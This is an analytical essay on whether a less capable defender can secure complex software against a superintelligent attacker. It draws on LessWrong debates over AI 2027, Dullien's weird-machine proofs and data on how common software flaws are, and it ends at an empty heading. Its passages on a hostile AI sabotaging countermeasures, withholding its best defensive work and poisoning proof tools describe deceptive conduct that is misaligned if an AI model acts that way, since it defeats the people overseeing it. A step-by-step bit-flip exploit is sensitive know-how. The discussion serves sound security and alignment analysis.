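# Can a weaker party secure a complex system against a superintelligent attacker?

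## The claim and what it would take to refute it

Computer security is the work of keeping a computer system behaving as its owners intend while someone tries to make it do otherwise. Nearly everything known about it comes from contests between people, or between people and tools that people wrote. Writers on AI risk have long argued about a more unequal contest, in which the attacker is a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including hacking, and the defender is less capable.

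In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis wrote that it is "near straight-up impossible" for a "non-superintelligence" to make a system of any real complexity that holds against a superintelligent attack. He thought preparation might only delay such an attacker for a little while.

The post grew out of a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, superhuman AI arrives by 2027, and by 2030 the result is either something like utopia or human extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied on 10 July with *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. If technology advances that fast, he argued, defences against bioweapons, hacking and persuasion advance too, and the AI's victory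 is far from assured. The next day Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong with his objections, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Ruthenis joined the argument in the long thread that followed, then wrote the shortform post to explain why the two sides kept talking past each other.

His explanation is that they think like members of different professions. Both see the world as a stack of abstraction layers, levels of description that each hide the details of the level below, such as source code, machine code and circuits. Ruthenis also counts cells, minds and governments as layers, so his claim reaches well beyond computers. The mathematician treats each layer as roughly sound and works inside it, proving code correct or teaching people to resist manipulation, and expects that work to last. The hacker assumes that every layer leaks, meaning that it fails to fully hide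 the one below, and that the patches leak too. This is close to *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, where the essayist Gwern defines the hacker mindset as extreme reductionism. For example, an attacker can drive the hardware running proven code into states the proof ruled out, and good rules of governance fail when somebody compromises the people who apply them.

The mathematician also expects a superintelligence to play superbly within the rules, while the hacker expects it to make moves that don't look like moves. Ruthenis mentions an exploit that varies the speed of a hard disk so that a nearby microphone can pick up data from a computer with no network connection. Someone watching only the software would see a disk behaving oddly, and someone watching only the room would see a microphone next to a machine, so neither would see the whole attack.

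He then concedes that every attack across layers starts from some layer, so a mathematician who takes hardware seriously can defend against attacks through hardware, and the same goes for the other layers. On his account, the mathematician lacks the habit of looking for combinations. That may well be true of most engineers, but it concerns how much effort and imagination defence takes and doesn't by itself show that defence is impossible. To show that, Ruthenis needs the further premise that no weaker party could ever survey the possible combinations well enough or build a system with few enough of them. He asserts the first half of this premise (the attack surface is "too high-dimensional") but doesn't argue for it.

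### A server that signs updates

A simple example can introduce most of the vocabulary for this dispute. A software company keeps a server that stores a secret key. Employees submit software updates, and the server signs each update once two different employees have approved it. To sign an update, the server uses the key and the update to compute a short string, the signature, that anyone can check but nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Customers' computers install anything with a valid signature.

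Whether a system is secure depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and which property must survive. A system is *secure* if it keeps that property against every attack the threat model allows, so the same server can be secure under one threat model and insecure under another. In a mild threat model, the attacker can send any bytes over the network, and the key must stay secret. In a harsher one, the attacker can also rent the room next door and bribe an employee, and the server must never sign an unapproved update.

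A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security property, and an *exploit* is the input or sequence of actions that uses it. Suppose the program reserves 1,024 bytes for the description of an update and never checks the length. An attacker who sends 1,100 bytes overwrites 76 bytes reserved for something else. The program lacks *memory safety*, the property that a program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. It may now be in a state its designer never intended, where further input works like a program running on an unintended computer, which security researchers call a *weird machine*. A *logic bug* breaks a rule of the program's own design without any memory error. For example, if the server counts approvals without checking who gave them, one dishonest employee can approve twice.

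The server can also leak its key even when every output is correct. If signing takes slightly longer with some keys than with others, an attacker who can time it precisely learns something about the key. A leak through a system's timing or physical behaviour, rather than its intended outputs, is called a *side channel*. The *attack surface* is the set of all points where an attacker can affect or observe the system, including the network port, the approval page, the power cable and the employees.

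*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification* on every allowed input. The specification states precisely what the program must and must not do. For example, it might say that the program signs an update only if two different employees have approved that same update. A *proof checker* is a small program that confirms each step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. *Defence in depth* means arranging several protections so that an attacker must defeat more than one. For example, the company might have customers' computers require a second signature from a separate server in another building.

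### What exactly is impossible?

Ruthenis's sentence can carry claims of very different strength. At its strongest it means that for every nontrivially complicated system a weaker party could build, there is an attack that works, and a superintelligence would find it. One counterexample is enough to refute this. It would have to be a complex system, built by a weaker party, for which no attack within the threat model works. Against such a system extra intelligence buys the attacker nothing, since there is nothing to find. An obvious candidate is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. (Ruthenis did write "near" impossible, so the strict universal claim goes slightly further than he does.)

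A fair test needs a definition of "complicated" and a threat model, both fixed in advance. Ruthenis sets no threshold for complexity, so his defenders can dismiss any system that withstands attack as trivial. A kernel that runs in real products should count as complicated, unlike a program that adds two numbers. As for the threat model, if "secure" has to cover an attacker who can replace the server's processor and coerce the whole staff, then no ordinary server has ever been secure even against human attackers, and the claim is true for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

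A system's clean record would not refute the claim. Perhaps nobody capable of breaking the system has tried, and surviving human attackers is weak evidence that it would survive a much better one. Abram Demski observes in *Security Mindset* that a designer can go on finding and patching flaws forever, and that secure systems require strong positive arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, draws a related contrast in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. An ordinary paranoid programmer who worries about a password file moves it somewhere harder to read, while a programmer with the security mindset worries about relying on the assumption that nobody can read it. Moving the signing server's key somewhere safer likewise defends only against an attack the defender has imagined. A sound guarantee would state its assumptions and show that no attack succeeds while they hold.

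The same standard applies to the pessimist. A list of broken systems, however long, doesn't show that every system can be broken, especially when few of their builders tried to prove them secure.

The claim is far more plausible if it covers only *most* complex systems. One verified kernel no longer refutes it, because a perfect proof about a kernel is almost no evidence about a hospital's billing software. Refuting this version takes evidence about the whole population of systems in use. A commenter replying to Ruthenis cites some from Buterin's essay, which claims that the number of bugs per thousand lines of code has fallen by orders of magnitude. The commenter also says that most people in these debates care less about absolute odds than about which interventions improve them. A reader could therefore accept that most systems will be breached and still want to know which few to harden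 first.

"Impossible" may also mean that securing the system would take too much work or computing. Much of the disagreement is about this claim, since Ruthenis describes the mathematician's programme as one that its supporters consider "very difficult, but ultimately doable". An existence proof is not enough to refute it. That would take an estimate of the person-years or computing needed to secure a system of a given size, and a defender who can supply them before the attack comes. Proofs that take less work to produce are strong evidence against this claim, but not against strict impossibility, which would hold however much work the defender did. The attacker's resources are also limited, since even a superintelligence has a finite number of computers, so the defender is safe in practice from a flaw that takes too much computing to find.

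Time also matters, because most defenders need a server to hold only until they can notice an attack and respond. If an attacker needs thirty days of timing measurements to recover the signing key and the company replaces the key every night, the attacker never finishes, even though the side channel is real. (This doesn't help against an attacker who has taken control of the server, because they get the new key too.) In general, the defender needs breaking in to take longer than responding, every time. Ruthenis grants some delay, so the remaining dispute is over its length. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes how that length may depend on whether AI can write patches faster and more reliably, and test them in a simulated twin of the real environment. If it can, the defender gains the advantage;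 otherwise, attackers keep a window between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. To refute the reading on which all delay is negligible, one would have to show that AI patching gives the defender the advantage even against an attacker who is better at finding flaws.

None of these readings settles whether humanity would survive a hostile superintelligence, which was the subject of the original dispute, so the security question has to be argued separately. Kokotajlo accepts that defences of Buterin's kind could prevent a quick, total victory for the AI, but he denies that they would win the war that follows. A French power grid that resists hacking does not help much against an enormous army of robots. In a 2026 post, Ruthenis credits the current kind of AI with the capacity for "unboundedly superhuman hacking", but judges that even the pinnacle of hacking would not be literally world-ending,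 so humanity might survive even if its systems were insecure.

### Who is defending?

"Non-superintelligence" covers at least three kinds of defender. The claim is most threatening to people working without AI, who must anticipate the moves of an attacker that thinks better than they do. But they still have ordinary tools such as proof checkers, and with a proof that covers every allowed input, they don't have to imagine the inputs one at a time. If people designed a complex system and proved it secure without AI, that would refute the universal claim for them and for better-equipped defenders.

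Humans may instead have help from AI that is weaker than the attacker, and Buterin's hopes rest largely on such help. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, he reasons that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and filters by then. Kokotajlo replies that AIs six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger side would think of a strategy they had missed or would sabotage their countermeasures. Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks six months is tolerable when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Both could be right, because a six-month lead might be decisive within a week in finding software flaws but matter very little in installing air filters. One commenter on Ruthenis's post suspects that even a modestly smarter adversary can find counterplans to almost any plan. To refute the claim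 for this kind of defender, someone would have to show a weaker AI securing a system that a stronger one then fails to break, for a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the gap between them.

Kokotajlo separately worries that no trustworthy AI of nearly equal strength will exist, because the rival developers will have raced just as recklessly. That is a forecast about which defenders will exist, and it can be correct even if weaker defenders can secure a well-built system.

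The last kind of defender uses a powerful AI, possibly as capable as the attacker, and relies only on the part of its output that people can check. It is unclear whether Ruthenis's sentence covers this case, since the humans are not superintelligent but the author of the code may be. The defender hopes that checking is much easier than inventing. A person who could never have found a proof about the signing server can still run a proof checker on it. Buterin has moved toward this approach, and by May 2026 he was promoting AI-assisted formal verification as a way to advance security, according to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*.

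An untrustworthy AI could withhold its best work. Davidson suggested in Kokotajlo's thread that a developer ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another fifty. If the experts listed a brilliant idea that the AI had left out, the developer would have grounds for suspicion and could then train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because employees would be unable to agree on whether an omission was sinister or a difference of judgement. A checker can't solve this problem because it only tests the proofs it is given.

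In the same thread, Ruthenis went further, writing that a hostile superintelligence would poison whatever tools it gave us, even mathematically verifiable ones, by exploiting bugs in the proof checker or in human minds. A flawed checker could accept a false proof. People could also misunderstand what a valid proof proves. For example, the AI proves that every signed update had two approvals, and the company assumes they came from two different people, but one bribed employee clicked twice. To refute the claim for this defender, people would need a specification they understand correctly and a checker they can establish as sound without the AI's help. Neither obviously requires them to be as clever as whatever wrote the proof, and they can work on both before any superintelligence exists.

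## How attackers look beneath a system's abstractions

Ruthenis asserted without argument that a weaker defender can't survey all the ways into a complex system. The best argument available starts from Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, which describes how a hacker treats an abstraction. The designer presents a system as a few kinds of thing that obey a few rules, but it is actually made of many smaller things that obey other rules. The hacker ignores the official description, learns how the smaller things behave, and rearranges them to get a result the designer wanted to rule out.

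A password check appears to let in only users who enter the right password. Inside the computer, the check and the password are both stored as bits, and nothing about a bit marks it as part of a password. An attacker who can change a few of those bits, or make the program interpret them differently, can get past the check without learning the password.

Gwern's physical example is a burglary. Bill Mason wanted to rob a hotel manager's office, but people were watching the door too closely. He broke into the suite next to the office and cut through the closet wall with a drywall knife. The lock on the office door made no difference because the wall was softer than the door.

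Gwern's explanation is that the properties people rely on don't exist at the lower levels. Tracing "permission" downwards eventually leads to circuits that go one way or another, or to plasterboard, and nothing there corresponds to permission. He concludes that ways around the rules must exist "unless carefully engineered away", which is an important qualification.

### Programming a machine nobody designed

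Security researchers have a more exact version of the same idea, called the weird machine. The term comes from a talk that described advanced exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with crafted inputs, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a page hosted by Dartmouth's computer science department. Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) defines the term formally.

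Dullien describes the machine the programmer meant to build as a set of states and rules for moving between them on each input. This machine does not exist in hardware, so the programmer writes a program that makes an ordinary computer imitate it. Some of the computer's possible states represent an intended state, and some are brief steps from one intended state to the next. Most are neither and have no meaning in the design. Dullien calls these *weird states*.

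A computer can enter a weird state, one the program's design doesn't include, because the programmer made a mistake, the hardware flipped a bit, or the program was corrupted in storage. The program keeps running and applies rules written for intended states to a state they don't fit, so each further input changes memory in a way the programmer didn't plan. The attacker's inputs now work as instructions for an accidental computer. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this computer that violates a security property. The attacker first steers the real program into a convenient intended state, then triggers the flaw, then sends the inputs that make up the exploit program.

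This computer is awkward to use because nobody designed its instructions, so the attacker has to work out what each one does. In slides for an earlier talk, Dullien (2011) called weird machines "really hard to control" and gave this as the reason attackers spend so much time arranging the starting state. Even then they may need luck, because they often can't know exactly how the program has laid out its memory. Finding a flaw is therefore not enough to exploit it. This difficulty gives defenders some protection today, but that protection shrinks as attackers get better.

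### One program, written twice

Dullien's central example is a small program that stores secrets. A user sends it a password and a secret, and it stores the pair. When someone later sends the same password, the program returns the secret and deletes the pair. It holds at most 5,000 pairs, and every password and secret is a 32-bit number, so there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guessing, so one who sends $n$ inputs should have at most an $n/2^{32}$ chance of obtaining someone else's secret.

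The threat model assumes a powerful attacker, who can stop the program at any moment, flip any one bit of memory, and let the program continue. The bit can be anywhere except in seven memory cells that represent the processor's registers, the small working storage it calculates with. Bits do flip in real memory chips, and the Rowhammer attack exploits this.

Dullien wrote two versions of the program. One stores its entries in a linked list. Each entry takes up three cells, which hold a password, a secret, and a pointer (the number of the cell where the next entry begins). To look up a password, the program follows the pointers from entry to entry.

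In this version, the attacker first uses the program normally, storing and withdrawing a few pairs to get one of their own entries into cells 6 to 8, directly before the defender's entry in cells 9 to 11. They also arrange for another of their entries to point to it, so that this pointer contains 6, or 110 in binary. Then they flip the pointer's last bit, which changes it to 111, or 7, and the program starts reading the entry in cells 6 to 8 one cell too late.

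| Cell | What the program stored there | How the program reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Attacker's pointer | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Pointer |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Not part of this entry |

The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The program finds a match, prints cell 8 as if it were the secret, and deletes the entry. To delete an entry, the program writes a bookkeeping number into the entry's pointer cell. Here the pointer cell is cell 9, so the number replaces the defender's password. The attacker can predict this number, which is 12 in Dullien's example, so the attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

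The whole attack took nine inputs, which someone guessing would get right about once in 477 million attempts. The program never left the path its author wrote, so popular defences that stop attackers from diverting a program to other instructions would not have stopped it.

The other version uses a flat array of 5,000 slots, each with one cell for a password and one for a secret. It has no pointers and checks the slots in order. Dullien argues that a flipped bit can have only five effects useful to an attacker. It can alter a password, alter a secret, turn a password into zero, turn a secret into zero, or give two entries the same password. In each case, he shows how an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same or a greater benefit from ordinary inputs.

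Suppose the flip alters a password. If the entry belonged to the attacker, they could have withdrawn it and stored it again under the altered password. If it belonged to the defender, the attacker didn't know the old password and doesn't know the new one either. To put an entry back in the same slot, the attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 other slots with dummy entries and then empty them, which takes up to 9,998 extra inputs. Dullien rounds this up to 10,000. By this argument, the flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, and those guesses would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding the password.

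Dullien lets the attacker choose inputs with any finite program, so this bound also applies to a superintelligence under the same threat model. Within that model, a weaker party can therefore secure a very small program against a superintelligence, which Ruthenis considers nearly impossible for complicated programs.

Dullien assumes in his proof that the program is secure when no bits flip, and he leaves two of the supporting claims for readers to check against the 45-line listing. The proof covers only a single bit flip outside the registers. The exclusion of registers matters because the program, while answering a request, keeps the number of the cell it is about to print in a register. An attacker who could flip a bit there could first arrange for their own secret and the defender's to sit in cells whose numbers differ by one bit. They could then request their own secret and flip that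 bit just before the program reads the cell, and the program would print the defender's secret.

### Attacks that cross layers

Ruthenis expects every such security guarantee to fail through a route its author did not account for, and he gives an example that shows why. An attacker's program, already running on an isolated server, sends out a file by making the hard disk spin faster for a one and slower for a zero, while a microphone records the sound.

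Someone analyzing a single layer would miss this leak because a change in the disk's speed doesn't count as output in software, and the microphone isn't connected to the server's hardware. To find the leak, someone has to notice that the disk's sound depends on the file and that the sound reaches the microphone.

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM* on research into weird machines in processors, also traces exploits to unintended interactions between levels of computation. On this view, fixing individual mistakes will not remove vulnerability, because it is built into the way people make computers.

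The disk example is weaker than it looks, though. The attacker already had a program on the server and a microphone within earshot, so the example shows how to get data out of a machine, not how to break in. A defender can also write a rule that covers both layers, such as "nothing measurable outside this room may vary with the data inside it". To follow it, the defender would soundproof the room and keep recording devices out, which would stop the attack even if the defender had never thought about disks. The rule is much easier to state than to enforce, but it shows that crossing layers doesn't by itself make an attack impossible to analyze.

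### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Gwern nor Ruthenis sets the case out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. A security property, such as "only someone with the password gets the secret", belongs to one layer of description.
2. The layers below don't contain that property.
3. Interactions between parts multiply faster than the parts do, since $n$ parts have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.
4. The defender must exclude every interaction that would break the property.
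5. A smarter attacker sees more of these interactions than the defender does.

The conclusion is that a weaker defender will always leave an opening that a superintelligence can find.

Transistors can enforce a permission, even though nobody will find one by examining a transistor. Gwern uses colour as a comparison. A single atom has no colour, but the right arrangement of atoms is reliably red. For his program, Dullien specifies which contents of memory count as each intended state. This turns the rule about passwords and secrets into a statement about memory cells, which he can then try to prove.

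*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) also locates weird machines in the gap between the programmer's model of a program and what the computer executes. It treats this gap as a problem of compilation, the translation of a program into a lower-level language, and people can improve a translation. So if a property is missing from the lower layers, that is a good reason to expect openings where nobody has improved the translation, but no reason to think that improving it can't succeed. This work has to stop at some layer, though. Dullien's stops at the memory cells of an imaginary computer, so it doesn't cover the circuits beneath real memory cells.

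The arithmetic about pairs is also correct. Ten parts have 45 pairs, a hundred have 4,950, and a thousand have 499,500. Attacks can also combine more than two parts, and a hundred parts can form 161,700 groups of three. But most of these possible interactions may be harmless.

In a LessWrong exchange about whether anyone could build an unhackable system for detecting rogue AI, one commenter noted that a system's complexity sets an upper bound on how hackable it is, but no lower bound. A very simple system gives an attacker nothing to exploit, while a complex one may or may not be hackable, depending on what code it runs and what inputs reach it. Showing that a complex system is hackable requires showing how an attacker can affect it.

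As an example, the other participant in that exchange sketched a cluster of computers that inspects hostile network traffic, so the attacker may well take some of them over. Each computer can reach a central supervisor only through a small separate device, which sends an alert with a fixed set of fields and encrypts it so that the supervisor can reject forgeries. An attacker who controls one of the computers can put false values into the fields, but can't send any other kind of message. With 100 such computers and a supervisor, there are 5,050 pairs of machines. Only 100 of those pairs are meant to carry messages to the supervisor, and all 100 use the same type of device, so the defender can analyse it once. The attacker can still raise false alarms or suppress real ones.

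Dullien is more pessimistic about complexity. He thinks it helps the attacker, and that even very small programs are complex enough to exploit. His linked-list program, for example, has only 66 lines. The flat-array program does the same job in 45 lines, but it is safer because it has no pointers, not because it is shorter. Without pointers, a flipped bit can't make the program mistake one kind of data for another. The flat-array program is slower, though, because it may have to search all 5,000 slots to answer a single request. Designers of real systems usually choose the faster option, which may be a large part of why so much software has been broken.

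The defender has to exclude every opening, at least if the property must never fail. This would be hopeless if the defender had to think of the openings one at a time. In the flat-array program, the attacker can flip any of 320,000 bits of stored data at any moment, before or after any sequence of inputs. Dullien covers all of these possibilities with five cases, so he doesn't have to parry imagined attacks one by one, a habit that *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* warns against.

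Dullien applies the same standard to the partial protections that real systems use. If a protection blocks only one way of programming the weird machine, the attacker has to find another way, but can then reuse it. Dullien therefore prefers protections that detect corrupted memory and stop the program, whatever the attacker planned to do next.

A method that hackers favour can also help the defender. Gwern imagines a hacker reducing a program to its most concrete form and trying every path through it until one breaks the program. If the search covers every path and none breaks the program, the defender has a proof that no such path exists. Large programs have too many paths to try one by one, so this works directly only for small ones.

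Dullien lists several memory errors that much of the security community considered harmless until somebody exploited them, including flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache. He thinks it is natural to misjudge flaws this way. Calling a flaw harmless means claiming that no program in an unfamiliar machine language can do damage, whatever state the machine starts in. If experts underestimate what other people can do with a flaw, they will probably underestimate a superintelligence even more.

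But a deeper view of a system helps an attacker only if it reveals something the defender missed, and within the threat model, the flat array has nothing more to reveal. Gwern points out that mindless processes such as evolutionary search can also find inputs that experts overlook, because they aren't guided by assumptions about how the system is supposed to work. A defender can run such a search without being as clever as the attacker, but unless the search is exhaustive, finding nothing doesn't prove there are no openings.

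The premises do support the weaker conclusion that a complex system probably has openings if nobody designed it with its lower layers in mind, and that a better attacker will find more of them. But the number of interactions doesn't show that a weaker party can't secure a complex system. For that, Ruthenis would need to show that every such system has at least one dangerous interaction that no weaker party could exclude, by design or by proof.

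### Is the record of broken systems misleading?

Many people find the hacker's view convincing because the news is full of broken systems. One commenter who disputed Ruthenis's claim thinks this coverage makes security look much worse than it is. Showing that something can be broken is more fun than showing that it can't, and researchers don't get paid for exploits that fail. Journalists don't write about those failures, or about computers that never caught a virus.

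This is a good objection to inferring from published attacks that *most* systems would fall. If the public hears about a hundred successful attacks and none of the failures, it can't tell whether attackers succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand. The objection also applies to Dullien's list of flaws that experts wrongly thought harmless, since such a list excludes the flaws that experts correctly thought harmless.

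*Technical Perspective* describes an exploit as a constructive proof of vulnerability, and a proof remains valid however its author came to publish it. A single working attack shows that a particular system was breakable and that a defence its designers trusted wasn't sufficient.

The public record is missing some successful attacks as well as most failed ones, and nobody knows which gap is larger. Criminals and intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to keep their successes secret. Dullien, who knows the people who write exploits, says that they dislike formal publishing and that much of their knowledge circulates as folklore.

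Even a complete record would have limited value for the question about superintelligence, because a better attacker might have succeeded in many of the recorded attempts that failed.

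## Why one missed flaw is enough, and how many AI systems find

How much a better attacker gains depends on how many flaws a system contains and how many of them the defender removes first. Suppose a system starts with $N$ flaws, any one of which would let an attacker break the security property. The defender searches first and removes each flaw with probability $d$. The attacker then finds and exploits each remaining flaw with probability $a$. A particular flaw leads to a breach only if the defender misses it and the attacker finds it, and the chance of both is $a(1-d)$. If the flaws are independent of one another, the system survives with probability

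$$(1 - a(1-d))^N$$

| Flaws at the start ($N$) | Defender removes each ($d$) | Attacker finds each one left ($a$) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 81% |

In each of the first two rows, the defender leaves about ten flaws out of a hundred. The weak attacker probably finds none of them. An attacker ten times better almost certainly finds at least one, which is enough to break in. To get back to a 61% chance that the attacker finds none, the defender would have to miss only one flaw in a hundred instead of one in ten.

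The attacker's gains have a ceiling, though. When $a$ reaches 100%, the formula reduces to $d^N$, and no further intelligence lowers it. Even a perfect attacker fails against the two-flaw system 81% of the time, because the defender has usually removed both flaws. To have a 90% chance against the same attacker with a hundred flaws, the defender would have to remove each one with probability 99.9%. In these terms, Ruthenis is claiming that complex systems have a large $N$ and that weaker defenders can't get $d$ close enough to 1. (The model assumes that a single flaw is fatal, which isn't so where layered defences force an attacker to combine several.)

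### What independence hides

The formula assumes that each flaw is found or missed independently, but some flaws are easier to find than others, and the easy ones are usually easy for both sides. Suppose ninety of the hundred flaws are easy and ten are hard, and the defender removes exactly the ninety easy ones. An attacker with the same skills would find those ninety and none of the ten. Measuring this attacker's skill on all hundred flaws would give an $a$ of 90%, and the formula would then predict a survival chance below one in ten thousand. Yet the system is safe from this attacker, because the defender has already removed every flaw the attacker can find.

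An attacker might instead be able to find only one flaw in the whole system, but a hard one that the defender missed. Measured the same way, $a$ is 1%, and the formula predicts a 90% chance of survival, yet the system falls. So if the prediction is based on the attacker's general skill at finding flaws, the predicted chance of survival can be too high or too low. Survival depends on how many flaws the attacker finds among those left after the defender's best search.

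Repeated searches may also miss the same flaw. From March 2021 to July 2026, Coldcard hardware wallets, which store the keys to people's bitcoin, generated their secret numbers with a software random-number generator instead of the hardware one that the manufacturer, Coinkite, had intended. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard*, Coinkite estimates that the secret numbers had only about 40 or 72 bits of randomness instead of 128. Forty bits allow about a trillion possibilities, which a computer can search. Thieves took bitcoin worth about $114 million.

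At least 15 reviews had missed the flaw, including paid audits and AI-assisted ones. The reviewers checked that the code for the hardware generator was present but not that the wallet used it, so a sixteenth review of the same kind would probably have missed the flaw too. If the reviews had been independent, each with an even chance of catching the flaw, all 15 would have missed it only about once in 33,000 tries. Nobody has established who found the flaw. Coinkite thinks it's plausible that someone found it with AI help, because the AI model Kimi K3 came out two days before the first thefts.

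Dependence between flaws can also help the defender. If a defender has a 90% chance of removing all hundred flaws at once and a 10% chance of removing none, $d$ is still 90% on average, but the chance of surviving the stronger attacker rises from 0.6% to about 90%. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaw works somewhat like this.

$N$ also changes, because programmers keep adding code. If each monthly release adds two flaws, with $d$ at 90% and $a$ at 50%, each release has a 90% chance of survival, but a year of releases has a 29% chance. Repairs can add flaws too. Lawson (2026), in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, describes AI agents that fix each bug by adding another complication until the code is a mess, because they rarely see the simpler design that would remove the cause.

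A program also inherits flaws from the shared packages it uses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an automated bug-finder called NOVA. As Help Net Security reported in *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), NOVA found 1,280 flaws in shared packages and 4,141 cases in which an application's code reached a vulnerable package.

### Do flaws run out?

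Fixing flaws makes a system much safer only if it removes a large share of them. In a 2014 article for *The Atlantic*, Schneier wrote that vulnerabilities are probably plentiful rather than sparse. If so, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different flaws, and patching the flaws one side finds barely slows the other.

Dan Geer, a security specialist, took up the question the same year in a lecture called *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. He proposed that the US government buy vulnerabilities at ten times any competing price and publish them so that vendors could fix them. This would work only if vulnerabilities are sparse, because removing one flaw is real progress when there are six but makes no detectable difference when there are six thousand.

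Eric Rescorla had already looked for signs that flaws run out in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If they do, people should find fewer in a program as it ages. He saw little or no evidence of this in a public database of vulnerabilities, and doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worthwhile.

The overlap between searchers can also be used to estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose two people search the same program independently, and each finds 50 flaws, 10 of which they both found. The second person found a fifth of the first person's flaws, so they probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total near 250. If both people tend to find the easy flaws, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total is higher than 250.

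Two measurements of rediscovery published in 2017 differ by a factor of about three. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that the software's makers hadn't known about. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile each year. The exploits and their vulnerabilities lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined over 4,300 vulnerabilities in two web browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that 15 to 20% had a second, independent discoverer within a year.

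The two teams measured slightly different things. Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from a private group that kept them secret, so another discovery counted only if somebody made it public. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate discoveries in popular software that many people were examining at once. Even at the higher rate, at least four in five vulnerabilities had no second known discoverer within a year, which is consistent with there being many flaws to find.

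AI tools may raise the rate at which separate searches find the same flaw, because models with similar training could be good at finding the same things. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a critical flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that starts a computer. Google's researchers found it in May 2026 with a pipeline built on their Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September. The faulty calculation dated from April 2008.

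To use this flaw, an attacker must reach a machine while it is starting up over a network, then send oversized error messages that overflow a buffer, which is enough to crash the machine. An attacker who also knows the firmware build can run code before the operating system loads. Google's researchers got a machine to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot, the check meant to prevent this, still switched on. Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking package in January 2024, but not this one. Two AI systems found within about four months what people had overlooked for 18 years, but this is weak evidence of a general rate because striking coincidences are more likely to make the news.

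NOVA's results suggest that flaws are dense. In two months it reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 85 matched anything already public. But NOVA's own pipeline confirmed the vulnerabilities, and Unit 42 named none of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. The public record also leaves out flaws that people found and kept secret, so others may already have found more than 85 of them. Lawson's experience as a developer also suggests that flaws are dense. He writes that agents find about as many bugs in a complex system as he asks for.

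The best evidence that a system can have few flaws left to find comes from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. According to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, curl's developers had used several AI tools over the previous eight to ten months to fix two or three hundred bugs. Then Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, searched the code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The developers accepted one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he rates modern AI tools far above older code analysers. Mythos may have found little because the earlier searches had left little to find.

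These results don't conflict if the density of flaws varies between programs. A typical open-source project may contain more flaws than anyone has the patience to remove, while determined maintainers of a small project find nearly all the flaws that current tools can detect.

### Buterin's falling bug rate

A chart in Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* shows "declining software bugs per 1000 lines of code, 1990-2025", as the podcast listing *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* (2025) describes it. If the decline continues, defenders should eventually have very little left to fix.

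Buterin took the trendline from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Published bug rates come from different kinds of software and rely on different definitions of a bug, so an AI-written survey of them is weak evidence for a 35-year trend. The survey also assumes that programmers use the best security options available, so at most the trend describes careful projects, which are a small part of the software in use.

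Even a real fall in bugs per thousand lines wouldn't show that $N$ has fallen, because programs have also grown. A program of 100,000 lines with one bug per thousand lines has 100 bugs, and so does a program of a million lines with a tenth of that rate. Nobody can count bugs that haven't been found, so a falling rate of known bugs could mean that code has improved or that searchers have reached the limit of their tools. A superintelligence would have fewer bugs per line to find in the first case, but in the second it could find many that the searchers missed.

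The trend would still support the narrower claim that if the best programmers can get the rate low enough, they can build a small system whose $N$ is nearer to two than to a hundred. The last two rows of the table show how much that helps.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

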